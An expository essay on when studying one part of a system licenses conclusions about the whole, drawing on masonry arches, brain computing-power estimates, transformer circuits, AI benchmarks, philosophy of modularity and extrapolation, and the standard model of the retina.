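# Extrapolating from a well-understood part to a whole mind

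## What it means to extrapolate from a part to a whole mind

Extrapolating from a part to a whole means studying one piece of a system closely and then drawing a conclusion about the entire system. In research on minds, the system may be a human brain, a worm's nervous system, or a large AI model. Researchers reason this way because they usually can't study the whole system as closely. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of brain cells at the same time, as Carlsmith noted in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and nobody has traced every operation inside a large language model.

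Three uses of the inference matter here. Some researchers estimate the brain's computing power from a region whose work computers can already imitate, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did with the retina. Others work out how a few components of an artificial neural network carry out one operation, and treat the finding as a guide to the workings of much larger networks. People who evaluate AI test a system on short, well-defined tasks, then infer whether it could do a whole job.

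Builders, accountants and physicists reason from part to whole every day and get the right answer. Logic textbooks call the bad version of this inference the "fallacy of composition", a name that can make all such reasoning look mistaken. An example is concluding that a car is glass because its headlamp is glass. Whether the inference is right depends on a few steps that people usually take too quickly to notice.

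### The five steps

Suppose someone wants to know the weight of a garden wall and owns a kitchen scale. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Describe the part. One brick weighs 3 kilograms.
2. Choose a scaling factor, the number that multiplies a measurement on the part to give a figure for the whole. The wall has 1,000 bricks, so the factor is 1,000.
3. Assume typicality, meaning that the unstudied parts resemble the studied one in the respect that matters. The other 999 bricks may differ in colour, but they should weigh about 3 kilograms each.
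4. Assume a composition rule, the way in which the parts combine into the whole. Weights add.
5. Check the result. Knock the wall down, load it on a lorry and drive over a weighbridge.

Multiplying the weight of a 3-kilogram brick by the 1,000 bricks in a wall gives 3,000 kilograms. This is a little too low because the wall also contains mortar, which nobody weighed. That is a failure of typicality, but it is easy to fix. The scaling factor also depends on a choice. Someone who divided the volume of the wall by the volume of a brick would get a number above 1,000, and would have assumed, probably without noticing, that mortar is as dense as brick. The composition rule, which is to add up the weights, is safe because bricks weigh the same however they are arranged.

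An arch's parts are just as simple, but it is harder to predict from them whether the arch will stand. Nineteenth-century engineers expressed the strength of a stone as the height a column of it could reach before its own weight crushed the base. The engineer Heyman's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* gives that height as 2 kilometres for a medium sandstone and 10 kilometres for granite. The vault of Beauvais, the tallest Gothic cathedral, reaches 48 metres. Piers carry more than their own weight, but even under a cathedral tower the average stress in them is less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength. Anyone who reasoned from the strength of the stone would expect a stone arch to stand with an enormous margin.

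But a semicircular arch stands only if the ring of stone is at least about 10% as thick as its radius. An arch with a radius of 5 metres needs a ring half a metre thick, and at 30 centimetres it falls down, whether it is granite or sandstone. Robert Hooke saw in 1675 that the forces in an arch follow the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down, and that whole curve has to fit inside the masonry. Mortar barely resists being pulled apart, so if the ring is too thin, the joints open like hinges and the arch folds up. Even a thick arch needs a temporary frame underneath until the builders set the last stone.

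The reasoning failed at the composition rule, because the strength of each stone does not combine into stability of the arch. The description of the stone was correct, and the stones are identical wedges, so any one is almost perfectly typical of the rest. Better measurements of the stone would not have helped. Hooke's chain can be used to predict the arch's stability very well, but the prediction depends on the shape of the whole arch, which can't be inferred from a single stone.

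The 10% proportion is the same for a 10-metre span and a 100-metre span, so a tabletop scale model is a good guide to whether the full-sized arch will stand.

The steps have a partial counterpart in AI research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the object, describing what its components do and how they interact, and testing those descriptions. These steps are enough for someone who takes a whole engine apart, but drawing a conclusion about the whole from only a part also requires the scaling factor and the assumption that the part is typical.

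### Brains and their computing power

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. The human brain contains about 100 billion neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, which travels along a fibre to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other cells. At a typical synapse, the spike can trigger a release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that effect in one number, the synaptic weight, though Carlsmith lists many other kinds of signalling that this simple account omits.

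The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Its visual areas process signals from the eyes after neurons in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, have done some processing.

To compare a brain with a computer, researchers need a common unit, and most use FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform roughly 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Researchers ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks by whatever method, so using the unit does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

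The answers come in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Carlsmith finds a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible, and the top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom. An omission as small as forgetting the mortar between the bricks would not noticeably change an estimate this coarse.

That range comes mainly from counting what neurons and synapses do across the whole brain. Carlsmith gives less weight to the "functional method", which scales up from one well-understood region. Some of the reasons are doubts about the description of the part. Nobody is sure how many FLOP/s it would take to reproduce a region's functions in full, or, for the visual cortex, what the region is doing. Another reason is doubt about whether the part is typical. The retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and a better model of the retina would not resolve that doubt.

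### Artificial networks and their circuits

An artificial neural network, which only loosely resembles a biological one, consists of layers of simple, connected units called neurons. Each connection has a numerical weight, and training adjusts these weights to improve the network's outputs. Most leading AI models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inside a transformer, components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Some heads do something very simple, such as those Trott (2025) studied in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which attend to the token immediately before the current one.

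A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identified computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which set out the programme of studying networks through circuits, defines one as a subgraph consisting of some of the network's features and the weighted connections between them. In a well-known example from language models, two attention heads work together. The first copies information about the preceding token into each position. The second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

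Researchers test such an account by ablation, which means switching off a component or replacing its output to see how the whole model's behaviour changes. If the account of the two heads is right, ablating either one should make the model worse at continuing repeated sequences.

Choosing the part is harder in a neural network than in something built of bricks. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the neuron a less natural unit than it looks. For example, Olah and colleagues found that one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks don't divide cleanly into neurons, attention heads or layers. So even the first step, describing the part, relies on a hypothesis about what the parts are.

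Much of the closest work has used toy models, small networks trained on a task simple enough for researchers to understand the result completely. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most detailed circuit analyses have been of small models with only a few layers. A toy model is a complete network with its own arrangement, not a part of a large one. Extrapolating from it to a large model therefore involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the circuit in the toy model has a counterpart in the large one, and the second is that this counterpart accounts for a good share of what the large model does.

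Neural networks lack the geometric guarantee that makes a small arch a fair guide to a large one. Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model extends to another, and compares the problem to sampling in psychology. A psychologist can at least try to test people who are representative of a population, but it isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be. Size is also a concern because, according to *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), researchers commonly expect larger models to spread a computation over more components and hold redundant copies of it. Switching off one component would then reveal little, because the others would still carry out the computation.

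### Tests of what an AI can do

A benchmark is a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Benchmarks increasingly test agents, and the tasks have grown longer, but a test still covers only a sample of the work in a job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in controlled tests than under real conditions.

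The part here is a subtask or a test item, and the whole is the complete task. A tester who averages the scores on a hundred separate questions treats them as independent, which is fine for computing a score. But the steps of a job often depend on each other. An agent that repairs a program has to find the fault, change the code and confirm that nothing else broke, and each step starts from the result of the one before. An early mistake can therefore ruin later work that would otherwise have been good.

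### Quantity, mechanism and capability

People draw three kinds of conclusions about the whole: how much of something it contains, how it works, and what it can do. The same five steps lead to each kind, but each needs different evidence to justify it.

Extrapolation has the weakest requirements when the conclusion is about a quantity, such as the brain's FLOP/s. The parts can differ from one another as long as the studied part is near the average, because those above and below the average offset each other. The estimate still needs a sound measurement, a reason for preferring one scaling factor to another, and some reason to think that the quantity adds up across parts. A figure that is accurate to within one order of magnitude can still be useful.

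Researchers can't average mechanisms, because if half the heads in a network work one way and half another, there is no typical head to describe, and a detailed account of one half would mislead about the other. The evidence has to come from intervention. Sharkey and colleagues consider a mechanism understood when people can use their knowledge of it to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. Olah and colleagues propose a similar test for circuits, in which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They concede that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's overall behaviour. As of 2020, they only hoped that researchers could, with enough effort, break down the large claims into small ones, which would supply a rule for composing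 claims about parts into claims about the whole.

Capability means which tasks a system can perform, and how well, in specific conditions. Bengio and colleagues include the conditions in their definition, and they matter because a system that succeeds with a tidy prompt may fail in a messy office. The direct evidence of capability is performance on the whole task under the relevant conditions. Inferring capability from anything less is extrapolation, and needs an argument that the tested pieces are typical and that success on them combines into success on the whole task.

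Support for one kind of conclusion does not carry over to the others, though people often assume it does. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, but only "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". A computer with that much power but no suitable program has the quantity of computation without the capability. Creating the program can also take far more computation than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10<sup>19</sup>.

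What a model can do is also a poor guide to how it does it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network instead learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers through periodic waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. The same review describes image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape. The two methods give the same answer on ordinary photographs, so testing a model on those photographs can't show which method it uses.

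## The conditions under which parts predict a whole

A wall weighs the same however the builder arranges its bricks, but an arch with its stones rearranged is a heap. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, turned that difference into a set of tests. In *Aggregativity* (1997), Wimsatt calls a property aggregative when, for that property, the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Such a property has to meet four conditions:

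1. Swapping. If someone exchanges parts with each other, or with equivalent parts from outside, the property stays the same.
2. Adding or removing. A change in the number of parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind.
3. Regrouping. If someone splits the system into sub-assemblies and puts them together again, the property stays the same.
4. No interaction. The parts do not boost or suppress one another in any way that affects the property.

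Mass meets all four. It is the only true case in a table of examples that Wimsatt (2006) gives in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*. Even volume fails, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Here is how mass compares with three properties that matter more for minds:

| Property | Swapping | Adding or removing | Regrouping | No interaction |
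|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy use | Only if the parts stay equally active | Roughly | Only if the parts stay equally active | No |
| Operations per second, peak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operations per second, on a shared task | No | Roughly, up to a point | No | No |
| Problem-solving ability | No | No | No | No |

The energy a brain uses at any moment is the sum of what its cells use, just as its mass is the sum of their masses. But a neuron's energy use, unlike its mass, depends on the neurons connected to it. They affect how often it fires, and it uses more energy when it fires more often. If a surgeon could swap two neurons with different connections, both might fire at new rates. So measurements of cells working in the brain add up to the correct total, but measurements of cells in a dish may not.

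The peak FLOP/s in a computer chip manufacturer's specifications add up, so a thousand chips have a thousand times the peak of one. On a shared task they complete fewer operations per second than that, because they wait for each other's results. For brains, the relevant quantity is the FLOP/s that would be enough to reproduce the whole brain. A program that reproduces every region and the traffic between regions does this, so the total FLOP/s for the regions and the traffic is certainly enough. It may be far more than enough, because a more efficient program could do the work of two regions at once. The total is therefore an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed, but calculating it requires an estimate for every region and for the traffic between them.

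In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrated how much easier a problem becomes when its parts can be solved separately. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 50 attempts each, or 500 in all.

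An aggregative property can be a product rather than a sum. In Wimsatt's example, a chain of amplifiers has a total amplification equal to the product of the individual ones, regardless of their order. This holds only for ideal amplifiers. Suppose one amplifier multiplies a signal by ten but can't put out more than 10 volts, and another doubles it. A 1-volt signal that goes through the tenfold amplifier first comes out at 20 volts. In the opposite order it comes out at 10, because the tenfold amplifier hits its limit. Someone who tested the pair only on faint signals would conclude that order never matters.

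Wimsatt thinks this kind of mistake is nearly the norm in the study of complex systems. Researchers find conditions under which the parts behave additively, study them there, and later forget the conditions. They also tend to prefer the division of the system that makes it look most additive, and come to regard that division as the natural one.

### Strong links and weak links

Most of what people want to know about a mind fails at least one of these tests. That would matter less if the parts interacted only weakly, a case Simon analyzed. In a near-decomposable system, interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good walls between its rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

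The smallest useful version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The table gives the strength of each link, meaning how many degrees per hour a cubicle warms for each degree by which its neighbour is hotter:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. If the cubicles start at 30, 20, 14 and 6 degrees, their temperatures change like this:

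| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 hours | 24.6 | 24.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 days | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 10 days | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

Someone who knows only about room A can predict its temperatures very well over a few hours. Its cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees, which average 25, and three hours later both are within half a degree of that average. After ten days, a forecast of 25 is wrong by more than 7 degrees. To correct it, the forecaster needs only room B's average starting temperature, which is 10. Whether B's cubicles started at 14 and 6 or at 19 and 1 doesn't matter. Simon's general claim is that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

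Near-decomposability justifies describing a part in isolation, but it supports extrapolation much less, because it gives no reason to think the other parts are similar. No measurement in room A, however careful, would reveal that room B started cold.

Simon conceded that hardly any imaginable systems are near-decomposable, but argued that such systems are common in nature, where most things interact strongly with only a few others. In most physical and biological systems, the parts that interact strongly are close together, so an observer can see where one block ends and the next begins. But nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so an observer cannot rely on distance to tell whether two patches of brain tissue belong to the same block.

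Non-linearity is another problem, which Understanding Society's *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises against Simon's view. Suppose room A has a powerful heater that switches on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. The slow leak through the wall would trigger it a little over two days after the start. Someone who had watched the room closely for the whole first day would not know the heater was there. A brain has many such switches, because every neuron has a firing threshold.

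### Sealed modules and open-ended thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that some parts of the mind are sealed off from the rest much more thoroughly than Simon's rooms. He thought this explained why psychologists have understood perception better than thought. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) summarises the argument. In his view, modules carry out perception. A module resembles a special-purpose computer with a private database. It can use that database and current input from the senses, but it cannot access most of what the person knows or wants.

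The best-known evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who measure the lines and find them equal still see one as longer, because their knowledge doesn't reach the system that judges length.

Reasoning is different because almost any belief can affect the conclusion. A chess player's next move depends on the position, whether the player wants to win or let a child win, and what the opponent seems to expect. Fodor compared this kind of thinking to scientific discovery, where evidence from one field can unexpectedly settle a question in another.

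Fodor concluded that researchers can make progress on a module without a theory of the whole mind, because the rest of the mind barely affects it. They can't study reasoning this way. In his 1983 book, Fodor jokingly proposed a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. If that is right, a perceptual module is a bad sample of the mind, because reasoning lacks the isolation that makes a module easy to study.

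Fodor returned to the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). *Yes, it does*, a reply to that book, separates two difficulties in the argument. One is that some features of a thought depend on the larger plan it belongs to. The belief that a shop closes at five might simplify one plan for the afternoon and ruin another, so nobody can determine its effect from the belief alone. The other is relevance, the problem of how a mind picks out the few beliefs that bear on a question without checking all of them.

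The evidence for sealed perception is weaker than the illusion suggests. Some experiments seem to show background knowledge affecting what people perceive. Fodor would count such a result only if the knowledge came from outside the module's own database, changed perception itself and not a later judgement, and affected the system people normally use, not a backup for poor conditions. These requirements are reasonable, but a defender who gets to decide what is in the database can explain away a lot of contrary evidence. In a commentary printed with the précis, David Caplan offered another explanation for why a system might look sealed. Most of what people know has no bearing on, for example, the grammar of a sentence they are hearing, so the system that works out the grammar would look sealed even if it had access to that knowledge.

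A more ambitious reply is that the mind is modular throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* names Peter Carruthers as a leading defender of this position, citing his 2006 book. Fodor, by contrast, limits modularity to the systems for perception and language. Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), describes the mind as a set of computational organs that helped human ancestors survive and reproduce.

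Carruthers bases one argument about evolution on a parable of Simon's. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One has to start over after every call. The other builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts and loses only the one in progress. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Natural selection faces a similar difficulty, so a complex mind probably evolved out of separate components too.

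Carruthers's other main argument is that no brain has time to search everything it knows before each decision, so whatever does the reasoning must consult only a little information at a time, as a module does.

The argument about search time is the stronger of the two because it applies to reasoning directly. But it shows only that each step of reasoning uses little information, not that the same information is unavailable every time, which is what Fodor meant by sealed. Carruthers uses a looser definition of a module that doesn't require it to be sealed in Fodor's strict sense, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to.

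The outcome of this debate matters less for extrapolation than one might expect. If Carruthers is right that the mind is made entirely of modules, researchers can hope to study reasoning piece by piece, as they have studied vision. But the modules would be specialised for different jobs, and perhaps none would be typical, so a measurement on one would still be a poor guide to the size or workings of another.

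### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers would have to look at the other parts to know whether one part is typical, and if they could do that easily, they wouldn't need to extrapolate. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To trust an extrapolation, one must know enough about the target to be sure that it resembles the thing already studied, but someone who knows that much may already know the answer. Steel was writing about extrapolating from animals to people and from pilot schemes to national policies, but the same difficulty arises in extrapolating from a part to a whole.

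Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only a few well-chosen stages of the process. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* goes through the main example in Steel's book, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers wanted to know which animal humans resemble. A controlled trial on people would be unethical. Surveys found more liver cancer among people exposed to aflatoxin, but Khosrowi explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) that many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer.

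Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize the poison. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats, the poison then binds to DNA in liver cells and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better model for humans than mice, though they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

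The method works because some stages are more informative to compare than others. If every route from the poison to the tumour passes through DNA damage, a comparison at that stage also covers everything before it, because earlier differences either show up there or don't affect the result. Steel calls such a stage a bottleneck.

Khosrowi argues that the method helps much less with predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed, and the question was whether the poison had caused cancers that doctors could see. In policy, the question is usually what will happen when a government does something new. Suppose insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one country. Whether they will work in another depends on whether people there hang them over their beds or fish with them, and there are no statistics on this before people receive the nets. Khosrowi suggests asking people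 how they would use them, which is sensible but less reliable than the comparison of liver cells in the aflatoxin case.

Steel's method avoids the circle, but only when there is a bottleneck, researchers can observe that bottleneck in the target, and they already have good knowledge of where differences are likely. It is also better at showing that a cause operates in the target than at showing how strongly it does. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* calls the method the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without it.

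Checking only a few decisive parts is a poor fit for estimating the brain's computing power, which is a total over many regions and has no bottleneck stage to inspect. The method is better suited to claims about mechanisms in artificial networks. Someone who has found a circuit in a small model can examine a large one and test a few decisive components without analysing everything else.

### Narrow experiments and first steps

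Researchers might avoid the circle by studying hundreds of parts separately. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist who worked closely with Simon, thought experimental psychology was doing this without making progress. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he wrote that he admired the symposium papers he had been asked to comment on, but that they left him "half distressed and half confused".

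Newell complained that psychologists kept discovering phenomena, running experiments to decide between two explanations of each, and then moving on to the next. For example, they tested whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. In twenty questions, every answer narrows the possibilities, but Newell saw no sign that the answers in psychology were adding up to a theory of the whole mind. In the terms used here, psychologists had many descriptions of parts but no composition rule.

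One of Newell's remedies was to build a single program that could perform many tasks, so that the theories of separate abilities would have to fit together. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), this idea took up much of Newell's later career. It led to Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell presented as a unified theory of cognition and worked on until his death in 1992.

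The best defence of narrow experiments is that their results add up when they measure a quantity that recurs across tasks. If the time needed to store an item in memory is the same in experiments on reading, arithmetic and chess, researchers can use the figure from one experiment in the others. Chemists built up tables of atomic weights in this way, one measurement at a time, and could then use them for reactions nobody had yet tried. Newell was right that the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions don't add up like this. But the defence works only if somebody checks that the number is the same across tasks, which is again a test of typicality.

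The "first-step fallacy" is a similar complaint about AI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the name in the 1960s for the assumption that early success shows a project is on its way to complete success. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, took it up again in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), which compares such optimism to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. Here the part is the early work and the whole is the complete project. The early work is usually the easiest, since researchers start with the problems they know how to solve.

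*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968) attacked Dreyfus's criticism of AI, treating the empirical and a priori components of his claims separately. That separation leads to the strongest reply to AI's critics. Early success is poor evidence of final success, but this doesn't show that the project will fail, and anyone who predicts failure has to produce evidence of an obstacle.

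Bar-Hillel wrongly argued in 1960 that no program could work out that "pen" means a child's playpen in "The box was in the pen", because this takes knowledge of how big boxes and pens are. Language models now translate such sentences correctly. Simon erred in the opposite direction, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

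The hill comparison is also unfair to some kinds of progress. A climber who records the height at every step can see the slope flatten. Similarly, many measurements taken over a long period, on tasks of increasing difficulty, are much better evidence than one early success, although the trend can still break outside the measured range.

### How the errors add up

When the conclusion is a quantity, these doubts can be quantified. Suppose someone estimates a quantity for the whole by multiplying a measurement on a part by a scaling factor. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about three). The part may also be untypical, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.0 (a factor of ten), and the scaling factor is uncertain by 0.7 (a factor of five). These figures are illustrative, but none is pessimistic for research on brains.

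When quantities multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add as well:

√(0.5² + 1.0² + 0.7²) = √1.74 ≈ 1.3

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or about 2.6 orders of magnitude, in each direction. For an estimate of one million, the interval would run from about 2,600 to 385 million.

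A perfect measurement of the part would barely narrow the interval. Reducing the measurement uncertainty from 0.5 to zero still leaves a span of 4.8 orders of magnitude, whereas halving the uncertainty about typicality brings it down to 3.9. Yet researchers usually put most of their effort into the measurement because that is the step they know how to improve.

Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic. For example, someone who wrongly believes that only spikes matter might undercount the activity in the part and then choose a scaling factor based on spikes too. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation rises to 1.8 and the interval widens to about seven orders of magnitude.

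Extrapolating from even a typical part can be misleading. Suppose the sizes of the parts again follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A few very large parts account for most of the total, and the average part is about 14 times as large as the median. Seven out of eight parts are smaller than average. A researcher who studied the median part and multiplied its size by the number of parts would underestimate the total by a factor of about 14.

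The 1.0 for typicality is the hardest number in the calculation to justify, because a study of one part can't provide it. The usual formula for estimating a standard deviation divides by the number of observations minus one, which is zero for a single part. Two parts give an estimate, but a very imprecise one. The 95% interval for the true spread runs from about half the observed value to 32 times it. With five parts, the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, which is at least usable. All of this assumes that the parts are a random sample.

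Researchers often study the parts that are accessible, simple or isolated from the rest of the system. Adding more such parts to an estimate for a whole brain or large model shrinks the measured spread, because the results agree with one another, but the estimate gets no closer to the truth. Similarly, someone who judges a crossword by the first clues they solve will think the whole puzzle is easy, and solving three more easy clues will make them surer.

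## The retina, how well it is understood and how typical it is

People who extrapolate from one part of the brain to all of it usually start with the retina, which grows out of the developing brain in the embryo. Neuroscientists can describe how it works better than they can for almost any other part, so the first step of the inference, describing the part, is unusually secure. The assumption that the retina is typical is much less secure, because some features that make it easy to study also set it apart from the rest of the brain.

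### The standard model

In the retina, photoreceptors respond to light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells carry signals sideways among the photoreceptors and bipolar cells, and amacrine cells do the same among the bipolar and ganglion cells. These five classes contain about 100 types of neuron, including about 40 types of ganglion cell.

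The neurobiologist Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, argues that one fairly simple scheme accounts for most of what these cells do:

1. Filter. Each bipolar cell adds up the light that has recently fallen on a small patch of the retina, giving some places and moments a positive weight and others a negative one.
2. Rectify. The synapse from the bipolar cell to the ganglion cell passes on rises in the signal and blocks falls, roughly as a one-way valve does with water.
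3. Pool. The ganglion cell adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells, again with weights. The total sets its firing rate.

In symbols, for one type of ganglion cell:

B<sub>i</sub>(x, t) = ∫∫ K<sub>i</sub>(x′ − x, t′ − t) S(x′, t′) dx′ dt′

G(x, t) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>x′</sub> w<sub>i</sub>(x′ − x) N<sub>i</sub>(B<sub>i</sub>(x′, t))

S is the light at each place and time, and B<sub>i</sub> is the signal in a bipolar cell of type i at place x. K<sub>i</sub> is the set of weights that cell applies to the light. N<sub>i</sub> is the rectifier, which in its simplest form turns negative numbers into zero. The weights w<sub>i</sub> determine how much each bipolar cell contributes to the ganglion cell's total, G.

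Most of the interesting behaviour comes from the rectifier. Suppose a ganglion cell receives signals from two bipolar cells, and a bright patch moves from the first to the second. The first cell's signal falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. Without a rectifier, the changes cancel and the ganglion cell stays silent. A rectifier counts the fall as 0 and the rise as 1, so the ganglion cell fires, and it fires again when the patch moves back. Physiologists found in cats both ganglion cells that respond to such a move and ganglion cells that don't, and were puzzled by the difference. In the model, the two kinds differ only in how strongly N rectifies.

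Other ganglion cells respond strongly to an object moving in one direction and hardly at all to the same object moving back. Meister explains them by adding a term for inhibition by amacrine cells. The amacrine cells that inhibit such a cell lie mainly on one side of it, and their signals arrive slightly late. An object coming from that side triggers the inhibition first, so inhibition and excitation reach the ganglion cell together and cancel. An object coming from the other side triggers the excitation first, and the cell fires before the inhibition arrives.

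Meister considers a model this powerful unique in systems neuroscience. He says that when three referees reviewed a report of a new retinal phenomenon, each independently explained how the existing model would produce it, including some of the numbers. But he also notes that, with enough suitable filters, the model can in principle compute any function of space and time. It could therefore be adjusted to fit a retina that worked quite differently, so a long list of phenomena it can reproduce is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's parts provide better evidence. Its rectifying units began as a mathematical guess about cat ganglion cells, and physiologists later identified them as bipolar cells.

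In the equations, the weights depend only on the distance and direction between two cells, so researchers can measure a small patch of retina and apply the result everywhere else. This is also an extrapolation, and it holds only roughly even within the retina. In primates, the size and density of the patches that ganglion cells respond to change a lot between the centre of the retina and its edge.

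### From gratings to natural scenes

Much of what neuroscientists know about the retina comes from showing it spots, moving bars, striped gratings and flickering checkerboards. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reviews how the retina responds to images closer to what eyes ordinarily see. The simplest common model applies one filter to the light and one threshold to the result. It does well on some artificial patterns but doesn't generalise to natural scenes.

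To find the reason, Karamanlis and Gollisch flashed up to 300 photographs at pieces of mouse retina and recorded about 900 ganglion cells (*Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, 2021). The single-filter model predicted some cells' responses almost perfectly and others very badly. In 72% of the cells, a picture with more contrast inside the cell's patch produced more spikes than an equally bright picture with less. A single filter can't reproduce that, because it registers only the weighted average brightness. Another 22% were insensitive to the contrast, and 5% fired more for uniform pictures.

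The 72% result is what rectified bipolar cells would produce, so it favours Meister's model over the single-filter model. The size of the effect varies between cells. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues, 2026) added a measure of local contrast to a single-filter model of marmoset retinas. This improved the model's predictions for natural films by 32% for one group of cells and not at all for another.

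The gap between artificial and natural pictures may also be smaller than earlier work suggested. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) fitted spatial filters to flickering noise and used them to predict responses to films. The correlation between prediction and response was only 0.02 to 0.08 lower than with filters fitted to the films themselves. But the study first refitted the rest of the model to the films, which made the test easier. Films also consist largely of broad areas of light and dark, which are easy to predict, so a small drop in the correlation can hide a larger change in the cells' behaviour.

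Virgili and Marre conclude that a model for natural films seems to need at least three layers of filtering and thresholding. Meister's basic equation has two, and his version with amacrine cells has three. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues built a three-layer artificial network that predicted the responses of salamander ganglion cells almost as well as the cells' own variability allows. They trained it only on the output of ganglion cells, but units inside the network also matched recordings of bipolar and amacrine cells from other retinas about as closely as such cells match one another.

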